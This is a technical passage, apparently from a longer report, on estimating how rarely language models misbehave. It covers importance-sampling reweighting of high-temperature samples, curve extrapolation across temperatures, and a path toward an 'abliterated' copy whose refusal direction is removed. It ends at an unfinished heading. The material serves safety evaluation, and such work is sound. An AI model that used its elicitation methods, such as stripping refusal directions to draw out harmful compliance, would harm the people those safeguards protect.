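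## Reweighting high-temperature samples to the deployed temperature

Evaluators can use misbehaving responses sampled at temperature 2 to estimate how often a model deployed at temperature 1 misbehaves, as long as they know how much the higher temperature raised each response's probability. *Importance sampling* uses this knowledge to correct each response separately. For a change of temperature, the correction is exact and takes almost no compute. But the corrections vary more between responses as responses get longer, until one or two responses dominate the estimate.

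### Turning one average into another

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the target model (the model at its deployed settings) gives response $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the heated sampler gives it. The heated sampler is the *proposal*, the source of samples that stands in for the target. The misbehavior rate $p$ is the sum of $P(x)$ over all responses that the judge marks with $h(x) = 1$. Multiplying and dividing each term by $Q(x)$ gives

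$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\,w(x)\,h(x)\,], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The last expression is an average over heated responses, so an evaluator can estimate it by drawing $n$ of them:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,h(x_i).$$

The ratio $w(x)$ is the response's *weight*. A response that the higher temperature made 400 times more likely has a weight of 1/400. Refusals add nothing to the sum, whatever their weight, but they still count toward $n$.

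The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is a product too. For a target at temperature 1 and a proposal at temperature $T$,

$$w(x) = \prod_t \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_T(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $p_T$ is the softmax at temperature $T$. The numerator and denominator come from the same logits, so the model runs once per token and the software applies the softmax twice. A proposal that changes the model itself, such as a steered one, needs a second run to get the numerator. If the deployed temperature is 0.7, the numerator is the softmax at 0.7, and the rest stays the same.

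### A three-token response

This example adds two tokens to the earlier case, in which the compliant first token's logit is 12 below the refusing token's. For each added token, the model chooses between a word with probability 0.9 and a word with probability 0.1. At temperature 2, those probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The table shows one response in which the model chooses the likelier word first and the less likely word second.

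| Token | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening | $6.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.0025 |
| Likelier word | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Less likely word | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Whole response | $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0012 |

If the judge marks every response with the compliant opening, 10,000 heated samples will contain about 25 hits. Their weights range from 0.0004 to 0.0036, with an average of about 0.0025. The estimate is therefore about 25 × 0.0025 / 10,000, or 6 in a million, which is the true rate. Its relative standard error is about 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 3 million responses to be as precise.

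An evaluator can check the reweighting code on a case small enough to solve exactly. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, limited the small model DistilGPT2 to two tokens after the prompt "This man is a" and calculated the total probability of outputs containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. They added the probability that the first token was on the list to the probability that only the second was. This took about 50,000 evaluations of the model because they had to evaluate it after every possible unlisted first token. A reweighted estimate of the same total should match the exact value to within sampling error.

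### Hits the proposal cannot produce

If the proposal can produce every hit that the target can, each term in the estimator has expected value $p$, so the estimate is unbiased for any number of samples. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal can produce every response the target can. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, require this only for responses in the rare event. The weaker condition is enough here because refusals add zero to the estimate.

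If the proposal cannot produce some of the hits, the expected estimate falls below $p$ by the total probability of those hits under the target. This error always makes the model look safer than it is, and drawing more samples does not reduce it.

Reweighting requires that the test can produce every response the deployed system can. Temperature alone never makes a token impossible, so only truncation can break this condition, as when the test uses top-k and the deployed system does not. Using the same truncation rule in both is safe, because raising the temperature never makes top-k, top-p or min-p discard a token they would otherwise keep. Any response that the deployed system could never produce gets a weight of zero.

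A neater design applies the deployed truncation rule first, at the deployed temperature, and then raises the temperature only for the tokens that remain. Every hit then has a positive weight, and the senseless tokens that ruin high-temperature text are mostly excluded. If the rule leaves only the refusing token, raising the temperature produces no hits by that route, which is correct because users cannot get one that way either.

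The weights must use the probabilities after truncation. Removing tokens raises the probabilities of those that remain, since they must still sum to one. If the surviving tokens hold 95% of the original probability at each step, an evaluator who puts the original probabilities in the numerator will understate a 100-token response's weight by a factor of $1/0.95^{100}$, or about 170.

This mistake is easy to make because the probability a sampler reports may not be the one it used. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list top-p sampling and processed log-probabilities among the causes of this discrepancy. (Most software reports a token's probability as its logarithm, called a log-probability.) They also warn against saving a response as text and splitting it into tokens again later, since the new tokens can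 differ from the originals. The evaluator should store the original token IDs and their probabilities under the distribution that they were drawn from.

### Why long responses defeat the method

The weights average exactly one over all heated responses, including refusals. The *mean squared weight* measures how unequal they are. It equals one if every weight is the same and grows as a few large weights come to dominate.

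Suppose the two possible tokens at a step have deployed probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At temperature 2, the likelier token is sampled 75% of the time and has a weight of 1.2, while the other is sampled 25% of the time and has a weight of 0.4. The mean squared weight is 0.75 × 1.2² + 0.25 × 0.4², or 1.12. Over independent steps like this one, the mean squared weights multiply, reaching about 290 after 50 tokens and 7 billion after 200.

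Over 200 such steps, the target picks the likelier token 180 times on average, and the heated sampler picks it 150 times. A heated response with 150 likelier tokens has a weight of about one hundred-millionth. A response with 180 has a weight of about 2 million, but only about one heated response in 14 million has that many. In a sample of 10,000, nearly all the weights will be negligible, and the responses that should contribute most of the total weight will be absent. The estimate will almost always be far too low, and on rare occasions a single response will make it far too high.

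A lower sampling temperature slows this growth but also produces fewer hits. The next table shows this tradeoff for the response with a compliant opening 12 logits down, followed by tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The last column gives the number of following tokens at which the growing spread of the weights cancels the gain in hits. Beyond that length, direct sampling is more precise for the same number of samples.

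| Temperature | Increase in hits | Mean squared weight per token | Tokens until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 times | 1.012 | 165 |
| 1.5 | 55 times | 1.050 | 81 |
| 2 | 400 times | 1.120 | 53 |

Real text mixes near-certain tokens with open choices, so these lengths are only illustrations. If every later token were a choice between two options with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the gain at temperature 2 would last for about 205 tokens. The table also leaves out the senseless tokens that take probability away from coherent hits as the temperature rises. Still, heating every token seems unlikely to work for answers several hundred tokens long. The method is unusable for a model that reasons at length before it answers, because if the mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.12 per token, it reaches about $10^{98}$ after 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

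### The spread among hits

The mean squared weight over all responses is a useful warning, but the precision of the estimate depends only on the hits. If the proposal produces hits at a rate $q$, and $c$ is the standard deviation of the hits' weights divided by their mean, then

$$\text{(relative standard error)}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1 + c^2}{q} - 1\right).$$

If every hit had the same weight, $c$ would be zero, and the estimate would be as precise as a direct measurement of a behavior with rate $q$. Unequal weights among refusals do not reduce precision. The method therefore suits misbehavior that a judge can recognize within a few tokens, such as a false "yes" or a forbidden command. An evaluator can sometimes arrange this by having the judge read only the first 30 tokens, for example, so that only those tokens need to enter the weight.

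*Effective sample size* expresses the same idea as a count. For a set of weights, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, calculated over the hits alone, is the number of equally weighted hits that would be as informative. Ten equally weighted hits have an effective sample size of 10, but if one of them has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it falls to 1.2. The relative standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, the same rule as for hits in direct sampling. In the three-token example, the 25 hits have an effective sample size of about 20.

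A low effective sample size relative to the actual sample has practical consequences. Li and colleagues studied reweighting during training, where the model that generates the responses gradually falls out of date. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, reweighted training stayed close to the ideal until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. A rate estimate can tolerate a much lower ratio than training can, but it needs a large enough number of effective hits.

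Beh and colleagues give an exact condition for the ratio of the estimate to the true probability $p$ to approach one as the problem gets harder. A hit of the kind the target actually produces would add its weight divided by $n$ to the estimate, and this amount must become negligible compared with $p$. When the proposal and the target are the same, every weight is one and the condition reduces to the familiar requirement that $np$ be large.

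Their analysis also shows that a proposal can't replace direct sampling if it produces the event being measured far less often than the target does. Raising the temperature can cause this on prompts where the model usually complies, or when the misbehavior requires a long, coherent answer. Beh and colleagues add that where direct sampling already works, it may converge faster than sampling from even a well-chosen proposal, at least in the Gaussian examples they studied.

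### How many samples are enough

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that a sample much larger than the mean squared weight guarantees accuracy for any bounded quantity. A smaller sample is often enough. For 200 tokens at temperature 2, the guarantee requires much more than 7 billion responses.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number actually needed is usually smaller. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which here is the average logarithm of the weight over responses drawn from the target:

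$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log w(x)].$$

The required sample size is about $e^{D}$, where $D$ is the divergence. A much larger sample will give an accurate answer, while a much smaller one will probably give a wrong answer for some quantities. One of their examples has the same structure as the two-token case. Each token adds 0.072 to $D$, so 50 tokens require about 37 samples and 200 tokens require about 2 million. This threshold is approximate because the logarithm of the weight varies from response to response. With 200 tokens its standard deviation is 4.7, so the true requirement could plausibly be anywhere from 20,000 to 200 million.

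For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that $P$ in this formula should be the target restricted to hits. When 50 tokens follow the compliant opening, sampling at temperature 2 requires about 15,000 samples, compared with 163,000 for direct sampling. When 200 tokens follow, it requires about 800 million. By this more lenient measure, heating helps up to 83 tokens instead of 53, so the conclusion about long answers still holds.

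The result has limited practical use, as Chatterjee and Diaconis admit, because calculating the divergence requires knowledge of the responses that the evaluator cannot sample. They also show that estimating the error from the sampled weights can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, the true answer is one, and the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small for every sample size up to a million, even where the estimate is well off. The error can't be detected from the weights until the sample includes one of the rare responses with a large weight. Effective sample size has the same problem because it is computed from the same weights.

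They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the result if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. For a misbehavior rate, the natural version uses the weights of the samples that misbehave. If one of these samples supplies 40% of the estimate, the estimate is not very reliable.

A small share does not guarantee an accurate estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case in which the proposal samples uniformly from a huge number of outcomes, one of which has half of the target's probability. Until that outcome is sampled, all the observed weights are equal and the check passes easily, but the estimate is only half of what it should be. In a language model, the equivalent would be a *missed route*, a way of misbehaving that sometimes occurs under the target but almost never under the proposal.

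### Heating only the opening

The easiest remedy is to sample only the first few tokens at high temperature and generate the rest at the deployed settings. Every later token then has the same probability under the target and the proposal, so it contributes a factor of one to the weight. If each of five high-temperature tokens multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.12, the total is 1.76, however long the response is.

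If the first of those five is the compliant opening, an evaluator needs about 64,000 samples for a relative error of 10%, compared with 16 million under direct sampling. Most of the text also lacks the nonsense that high temperatures produce, which makes it easier to judge.

The estimate remains unbiased wherever the switch occurs, but the evaluator loses the extra hits from any route that branches off later. If a model starts to comply but usually begins to refuse at the fortieth token, heating the first five tokens will not make it more likely to keep complying. Nor will it make a false claim at the end of a long report more common. The evaluator could instead heat a few tokens around the point where the misbehavior is decided, but would have to know where that was. For a model that reasons first, heating could start at the answer, though this would not help with misbehavior already decided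 during the reasoning.

Angell and colleagues use this method with steered models. They generate the opening tokens from the unsafe version, then switch to the target model. They choose how many tokens to generate before switching by testing a range of settings on a tenth of their prompts.

### Drawing some whole responses from the target

Another remedy is to draw a fixed share $\alpha$ of the responses from the target and the rest from the heated sampler. Before each response, the software chooses one of the two and uses it throughout. The proposal is then a mixture, with

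$$Q_{\text{mix}}(x) = \alpha P(x) + (1 - \alpha)\,Q(x), \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q_{\text{mix}}(x)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, no response can have a weight above 10. The evaluator has to apply this formula to every response, including those sampled from the target, but can compute both probabilities from the same logits. The mixture can also produce every response that the target can, so sampling from it doesn't rule out any of the target's possible hits.

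A tenth of the samples go to a source that almost never produces a hit, so the hit rate falls by only about a tenth. However, a weight cap of 10 can still allow a large error when the true rate is 6 in a million. In a sample of 10,000, one hit with a weight of 10 would add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, about 160 times the true rate.

Since the cap ensures $w \le 1/\alpha$, the average of $w^2 h$ is at most $p/\alpha$, and the squared relative error is at most $1/(\alpha n p)$, which is the error of direct sampling with $\alpha n$ responses. The mixture can therefore never do much worse than spending a tenth of the budget on direct sampling, and it does far better if the heated sampler covers the hits well. The cap also gives the weights a known maximum, which makes it possible to put a valid confidence bound on the rate.

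Mixing does not make heated sampling work for long responses. When 200 heated tokens follow the compliant opening, the hits that matter are typically thousands of times less likely under the heated sampler than under the target, so in practice nearly all of them have to come from the target's share of the samples. The mixture is then effectively direct sampling with fewer samples. Mixing works best as a safeguard added to a proposal that heats only the opening.

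Mixing at every token does not give the same protection. In this method, the sampler draws each token from a weighted average of the target's and the proposal's next-token probabilities, with weight $\alpha$ on the target. Each token's ratio of target to mixture probability is at most $1/\alpha$, but the ratios multiply, so the cap after $L$ tokens is $1/\alpha^L$. For 50 tokens, the cap is $10^{50}$ with $\alpha = 0.1$ and about $10^{15}$ with $\alpha = 0.5$.

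Angell and colleagues include token-by-token mixing in their method and point out that it keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence finite, though a finite divergence can still be far too large. Token-by-token mixing helps mainly by moving the sampling distribution at each token closer to the target, much as lowering the temperature would. With equal shares, the mean squared weight in the two-token example falls from 1.12 per token to 1.04. Over 200 tokens this compounds to about 2,000, whereas mixing whole responses in equal shares gives at most 2.

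### Changing the weights instead

An evaluator could also cap the largest weights. Researchers who train language models often do this, accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. But capping can only lower an estimated misbehavior rate, so the bias makes the model look safer. Capping also affects the hits whose frequency the heated sampler understates most, because those have the largest weights.

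Zhao and colleagues use *self-normalized* importance sampling, which divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by $n$. This introduces some bias, but it is necessary when probabilities are known only up to a constant. For a change of temperature the constant is known, so there is little reason to accept the bias. Dividing by the total also makes the estimate depend on the refusals' weights, which may be much more unequal than the hits' weights.

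### When two engines disagree

The calculation so far relies on the probabilities being correct. They vary slightly with the software that computes them, which matters if one program generates the responses and another computes the probabilities for the numerator.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an *inference engine*, built for speed, generates responses and a separate training engine scores them. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two on identical weights and text. Their log-probabilities differ little on average, but the difference approaches 1.0 for a few tokens, which changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7. In one response from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the most likely continuation of "The problem states" was "that" in one engine and a colon and a line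 break in the other.

The cause is rounding error, which probably also explains why responses at temperature zero vary. The errors depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the software and with how many requests the processor handles at once. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, mainly blame BF16, a popular 16-bit number format. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 for FP16, an older 16-bit format. The researchers warn that the small errors accumulate over the tokens of a response.

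*Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning system, reports an absolute difference in log-probability of 0.0122 for a 4-billion-parameter model in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. If errors of 0.0122 per token were independent, they would largely cancel, and the weight of a 200-token response would be off by roughly 20%. If they all had the same sign, it would be off by a factor of 11. For FP16, the corresponding errors are about 2% and 38%. The actual error presumably lies between these extremes, and rare large errors make the estimate that assumes independence too low.

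Rare behavior is especially exposed to these errors. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement about a token as a shift $\varepsilon$ in its log-odds and show that the ratio of the two engines' probabilities is

$$k = p + (1 - p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token. A shift of 1 changes the ratio by less than 2% for a token with probability 0.99, but by a factor of 2.7 for a token with probability 0.001. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of the shift hardly depends on the token's probability. Misbehavior usually begins with a token the model is very unlikely to choose, so the full error goes straight into the weight.

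The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through a few of many specialized sub-networks. A small rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. In one such model after training, Yu and colleagues found that $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged about 7 but its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme disagreements dominated. In an ordinary model they measured for comparison, the shifts stayed close to zero.

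Temperature reweighting can easily avoid mismatched rounding errors because it doesn't need a second engine. If the sampler records the probabilities at both temperatures from the logits it used to draw each token, the rounding errors are the same and the weight is exact for that engine. The engine still has to be the one that serves users. If a company serves a compressed version of its model to save money, an estimate made with the uncompressed version describes a slightly different model from the one deployed.

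Steered proposals need a second pass, and software that always rounds the same way prevents numerical mismatch between the passes. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that an inference engine and a training engine gave identical probabilities for every token after both were patched to do their arithmetic in a fixed order. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* describes a generation engine with the same property, though it runs somewhat slower.

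### What an outside evaluator would need

Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, because steering changes the model's internal activations. An outsider can do temperature reweighting without the weights if the interface accepts a temperature above the deployed one, reports any truncation, and returns the probability of every sampled token at both temperatures.

A list of the most likely tokens is a poor substitute. Suppose the interface samples at temperature 2 but reports probabilities at temperature 1, for the top 20 tokens and the sampled one. The evaluator needs the sum of the square roots of all the probabilities in the vocabulary to work out the sampled token's probability at temperature 2. If the unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.001, they add about 0.1 to that sum when ten tokens share it equally, and about 7 when 50,000 do. When one token dominates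 the list, the listed tokens contribute slightly more than 1. The same list is therefore consistent with weights for a single token that differ by a factor of about seven. An interface that could score a given text at a chosen temperature would remove this uncertainty.

Reweighting is also harder for models that reason before answering. If the reasoning is sampled at high temperature along with the answer, Angell and colleagues' formula for such models requires the probabilities of both, even when the judge reads only the answer. The evaluator therefore can't calculate the weight if the interface hides the reasoning or returns only a summary of it. Raising the temperature only for the answer would avoid this problem, because the reasoning would have the same probability under the target and the proposal, but the interface would have to let the evaluator change the temperature partway through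 a response.

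## Extrapolating a fitted curve to the deployed setting

An evaluator who sees only a model's text, without token probabilities, cannot reweight the samples but can still count how often misbehavior occurs at several high temperatures and extrapolate to the deployed setting. Extrapolation also avoids the huge weights that make importance sampling unreliable on long responses, but its accuracy depends on the shape chosen for the curve.

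### From counts to a prediction

The evaluator picks settings where hits are common, such as temperatures of 2 and 1.5, and draws enough responses at each to get perhaps 100 hits. The evaluator then converts each measured rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, plots the log-odds against $1/T$, fits a straight line, and reads the line's value at the deployed temperature. The fit uses $1/T$ because the odds for a single logit gap $g$ are $e^{-g/T}$, and the logarithm of these odds, $-g/T$, is linear in $1/T$.

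Some methods fit the logarithm of the rate instead of the log-odds. The two are almost the same for rare behavior, but they differ when the rate is near 50%. Suppose the odds of misbehavior start at 1 and fall tenfold at each of five equal steps, ending at 1 in 100,000. A line through the logarithms of the first two rates, 50% and 9.1%, predicts a final rate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.

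Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. The predicted log-odds at temperature 1 is three times the value measured at 1.5 minus twice the value measured at 2. With 100 hits at each setting, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.1, but the prediction has a standard error of about 0.36. For a prediction at temperature 0.7, the standard error is 0.72, so the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the estimated rate to four times it. If the line were the right curve, that would be good precision for a behavior with a rate of 1 in a million.

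### Slope and curvature for one token

For a single choice of token, the shape of the curve follows from the softmax. Let $b = 1/T$, let $B$ be the set of tokens that lead to misbehavior, and let $G$ be all the others. The odds of misbehavior are

$$O(b) = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} e^{b z_i}}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{b z_j}}.$$

Differentiating the logarithm of the numerator gives $\sum_B z_i e^{b z_i} / \sum_B e^{b z_i}$. This is the mean logit of the bad tokens, weighted by their probabilities at that temperature. The denominator works the same way, so

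$$\frac{d \ln O}{db} = \bar z_B(b) - \bar z_G(b).$$

The means depend on $b$, because a change of temperature shifts probability between the tokens within each set. Differentiating once more turns each mean into a variance:

$$\frac{d^2 \ln O}{db^2} = \mathrm{Var}_B(z) - \mathrm{Var}_G(z).$$

With one bad token and one refusing token, both variances are zero and the line is exact. If several bad tokens have different logits and refusal is still a single token, the variance for the bad tokens is positive and the variance for refusal is zero. The curve then bends upward everywhere, so a line fitted at high temperature falls below it at lower temperatures. The evaluator will therefore underestimate the misbehavior rate, and collecting more samples at the same temperatures won't correct the error.

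### Two routes to the same misbehavior

Suppose the refusing token has a logit of 0, one bad token has a logit of −9, and a thousand other bad tokens each have a logit of −18. At inverse temperature $b$, the odds of misbehavior are $e^{-9b} + 1000\,e^{-18b}$. The table compares these odds with a line through the values at temperatures 2 and 1.5.

| Temperature | Share of hits from the token at −9 | True odds | Odds on the line |
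|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 1 | 89% | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The prediction is about four times too low at temperature 1 and 86 times too low at 0.7. At temperature 2, the thousand unlikely tokens together produce 92% of the hits, so their large gap determines the slope of the line. At 0.7, nearly all the hits come from the token at −9.

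Measuring closer to the deployed temperature reduces the error. A line through temperatures 1.5 and 1.2 gives odds of $8.5 \times 10^{-5}$ at temperature 1, which is 1.6 times too low, but its estimate at 0.7 is still more than 11 times too low. Measuring at lower temperatures also takes more samples. Getting 100 hits takes about 116,000 samples at temperature 1.2, compared with about 12,000 at 1.5.

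A quadratic fitted to the exact values at temperatures 2, 1.5 and 1.2 comes within 4% of the true odds at temperature 1, but its estimate at 0.7 is three times too high. Below about 0.62, it predicts that misbehavior becomes more common as the temperature falls. The quadratic is also far more sensitive to noise than a straight line. With 100 hits at each of the three temperatures, one standard error in its estimate at 0.7 is a factor of 12.

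### Curves that bend the other way

The line can also be too high. This happens when the logits of the harmless tokens vary more than those of the bad ones, for example when a high temperature fills the output with nonsense.

Suppose one refusing token has a logit of 0, one bad token has a logit of −9, and 50,000 nonsense tokens each have a logit of −18, and the judge counts nonsense as harmless. The odds of misbehavior are 0.0015 at temperature 2 and 0.0019 at temperature 1.5. They rise as the temperature falls because the nonsense tokens lose probability even faster than the bad token does. A straight line through these two points, plotted as log odds against the inverse of temperature, predicts odds of 0.0028 at temperature 1, which is 23 times the true value of $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$.

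In this example, the evaluator can correct the estimate by excluding nonsense. The odds of the bad token against the refusing token are exactly $e^{-9b}$, and nonsense is too rare at temperature 1 to make a real difference. The correction works less well for complete responses, because a long harmful answer has more chances to turn into nonsense than a short refusal.

Pooling prompts bends the curve upward. If one prompt has a gap of 9 and a thousand others have a gap of 18, their average rate follows almost the same curve as the two-route example, scaled down by a factor of 1,001. A line fitted to the average will therefore be too low, even if every prompt follows its own line exactly.

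The prompts that dominate an average may also have little to do with the risk in question. Larsen sorted the harmful requests by keyword, and those about copyrighted material, roughly an eighth of the set, drew full compliance 45.9% of the time. Over the whole set, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its responses. If both figures describe the same model, nearly all of that compliance came from the copyright requests, and a curve fitted to the average would be almost no use for estimating compliance with requests for bomb-making instructions. Fitting each prompt separately avoids this problem but requires enough hits on every prompt.

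### Why complete responses give no guarantee

For a complete response, the rule about curvature gains an extra term. At each step $t$, let $\mu_t$ and $v_t$ be the mean and variance of the logits over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities at the current temperature. Define a response's score as

$$s(x) = \sum_t (z_{x_t} - \mu_t),$$

which is high if the response mostly uses tokens with above-average logits. If $P$ is the misbehavior rate and $\mathbb{E}_B$ and $\mathrm{Var}_B$ refer to misbehaving responses only, then

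$$\frac{d \ln P}{db} = \mathbb{E}_B[s], \qquad \frac{d^2 \ln P}{db^2} = \mathrm{Var}_B(s) - \mathbb{E}_B\Big[\sum_t v_t\Big].$$

Variety among the misbehaving responses bends the curve upward, as it does for a single token. But every uncertain token choice adds to the second term, which bends the curve downward. Both terms can grow with response length, and either can be larger. The contributions of the later tokens cancel exactly if the judge counts every continuation after a bad opening, but generally not if it counts only coherent and useful ones.

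In the earlier example of a 100-token answer, the chance of a usable compliant answer was $9.8 \times 10^{-6}$ at temperature 1.2 and $6 \times 10^{-16}$ at 1.5, because nonsense ruined nearly every answer at the higher temperature. Fitting a line to the logarithms of those two values against inverse temperature and extending it to temperature 1 gives about 160,000, which is impossible for a probability. The true rate is $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$. No evaluator would see a hit at 1.5 here, but a milder version of the same collapse could produce a plausible estimate that is far too high.

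### A check against measured refusals

No published study seems to have extrapolated a misbehavior rate from higher temperatures to a lower one and then checked the result against a rate counted directly at the lower temperature. Anthropic's forecasts have been tested in a comparable way, across up to three orders of magnitude, but they extrapolate over the number of queries rather than temperature.

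Howard and colleagues did no extrapolation, but the refusal rates they measured allow a rough check. For WildJailbreak, the largest of their three prompt sets, they report how often each model still refused the prompts it had refused under greedy decoding. The next table shows the share of responses in which the model no longer refused. The predictions come from a log-odds line through the values at temperatures 2 and 1.5.

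| Model | Lost at $T = 2$ | Lost at $T = 1.5$ | Predicted at $T = 1$ | Measured at $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6.8% | 5.1% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.0% | 5.1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.7% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

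The line is too low for all seven models, by 7% to a factor of six. On the two smaller prompt sets, it is too low in most cases and too high in a few, some of which could be due to sampling noise.

The error is in the direction one would expect from pooling hundreds of prompts. Degenerate text probably accounts for some of the two largest errors, because it counts here as a lost refusal. For Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, losses increased sharply between temperatures 1.5 and 2, which made the line too steep. All the models also used truncation, which complicates the curve further. The table is therefore closer to what an evaluator would get by applying the method without much care than to a clean test of the single-token theory. It also covers only a short extrapolation of a fairly common event, and errors could well be larger for an event with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

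Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) published data in *PosteriorBench* that would support a much better test. They sampled 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B to each of 20 prompts, at temperature 1 and without truncation, and used text rules to check them for seven behaviors, such as profanity and Chinese characters in the output. For 108 combinations of prompt and behavior, they found at least 500 hits, with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Someone would only need to sample the same small model at higher temperatures, extrapolate to temperature 1, and compare the results with these measured rates. The responses have at most 50 tokens, so the test would not cover long answers, but it might still expose some bad fits. For instance, at high temperatures the model would presumably produce some Chinese characters by picking tokens at random, which is not how it produces them at temperature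 1.

### A path between two models

Temperature isn't the only setting that an evaluator can vary. *Logit path extrapolation*, a method from May 2026, instead varies the mixture of two models. One is the model under test. The other is a less safe variant of it, which misbehaves often. At every token, the sampler combines their logits as

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

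The sampler is the unsafe variant at $\alpha = 0$ and the original model at $\alpha = 1$. The developers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B. Their unsafe variant was an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusal. They sampled at temperature 1 and used GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

For each harmful request, the procedure starts near the original model, at $\alpha = 0.95$, and moves toward the unsafe model in steps of 0.05. It draws ten responses at each step and stops when at least half of them comply. It then moves back toward the original model, drawing up to 100 responses at each value of $\alpha$, until none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to the original model, at $\alpha = 1$. The fit uses only rates below 50%, where the developers found that the logarithm of the rate was roughly linear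 in $\alpha$. If fewer than two values of $\alpha$ produce any compliant responses, the method returns a default estimate of 1 in a million, which happened for fewer than one prompt in 100 on average.

The test used the 200 standard requests in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The developers kept the requests that the original model never complied with in 100 tries, then split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 tries. They measured how well each method could tell the two groups apart from a limited number of responses. Logit path extrapolation did as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling.

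The comparison with importance sampling may overstate the new method's advantage. The importance-sampling baseline sampled entire responses from the abliterated model and reweighted them, which is close to the worst case for long answers. A version that used the abliterated model for only the opening tokens would have been a stronger baseline.

### Ranking prompts and estimating rates

The figure of 30 times comes from AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen request from the group with some compliance gets a higher estimate than one from the group with none. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low.

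This measure is sensible for deciding which requests need closer testing, but it doesn't show whether an estimate of 1 in 100,000 is accurate to within a factor of two or a factor of 50. The developers also plotted fitted lines against directly measured rates for some randomly chosen requests. An evaluator checking against a permitted rate would need the typical and worst errors across all the requests.

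The fitting rule also introduces bias, because it leaves out any value of $\alpha$ at which no sampled response complies. Suppose the true compliance rate at some value of $\alpha$ is 0.3%. In 100 responses, there is a 26% chance of at least one compliant response, and the measured rate is then at least 1%, more than three times too high. The fitted point closest to the original model therefore tends to be too high. A fit based on the likelihood of the counts could include the zeros and remove most of this bias.

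The curvature rule for a single token also applies to this path, with each token's logit replaced by the difference $d = z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{unsafe}}$. The slope of the log-odds in $\alpha$ is the mean of $d$ over the bad tokens minus its mean over the others, and the curvature is the variance of $d$ among the bad tokens minus its variance among the others. A straight line is therefore most plausible when the two models differ by a similar amount on every bad token. This may be roughly true when the unsafe model is a copy of the original that has lost only its tendency to refuse, but it is less likely when the two models were trained differently.

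### The insult that the unsafe model never uses

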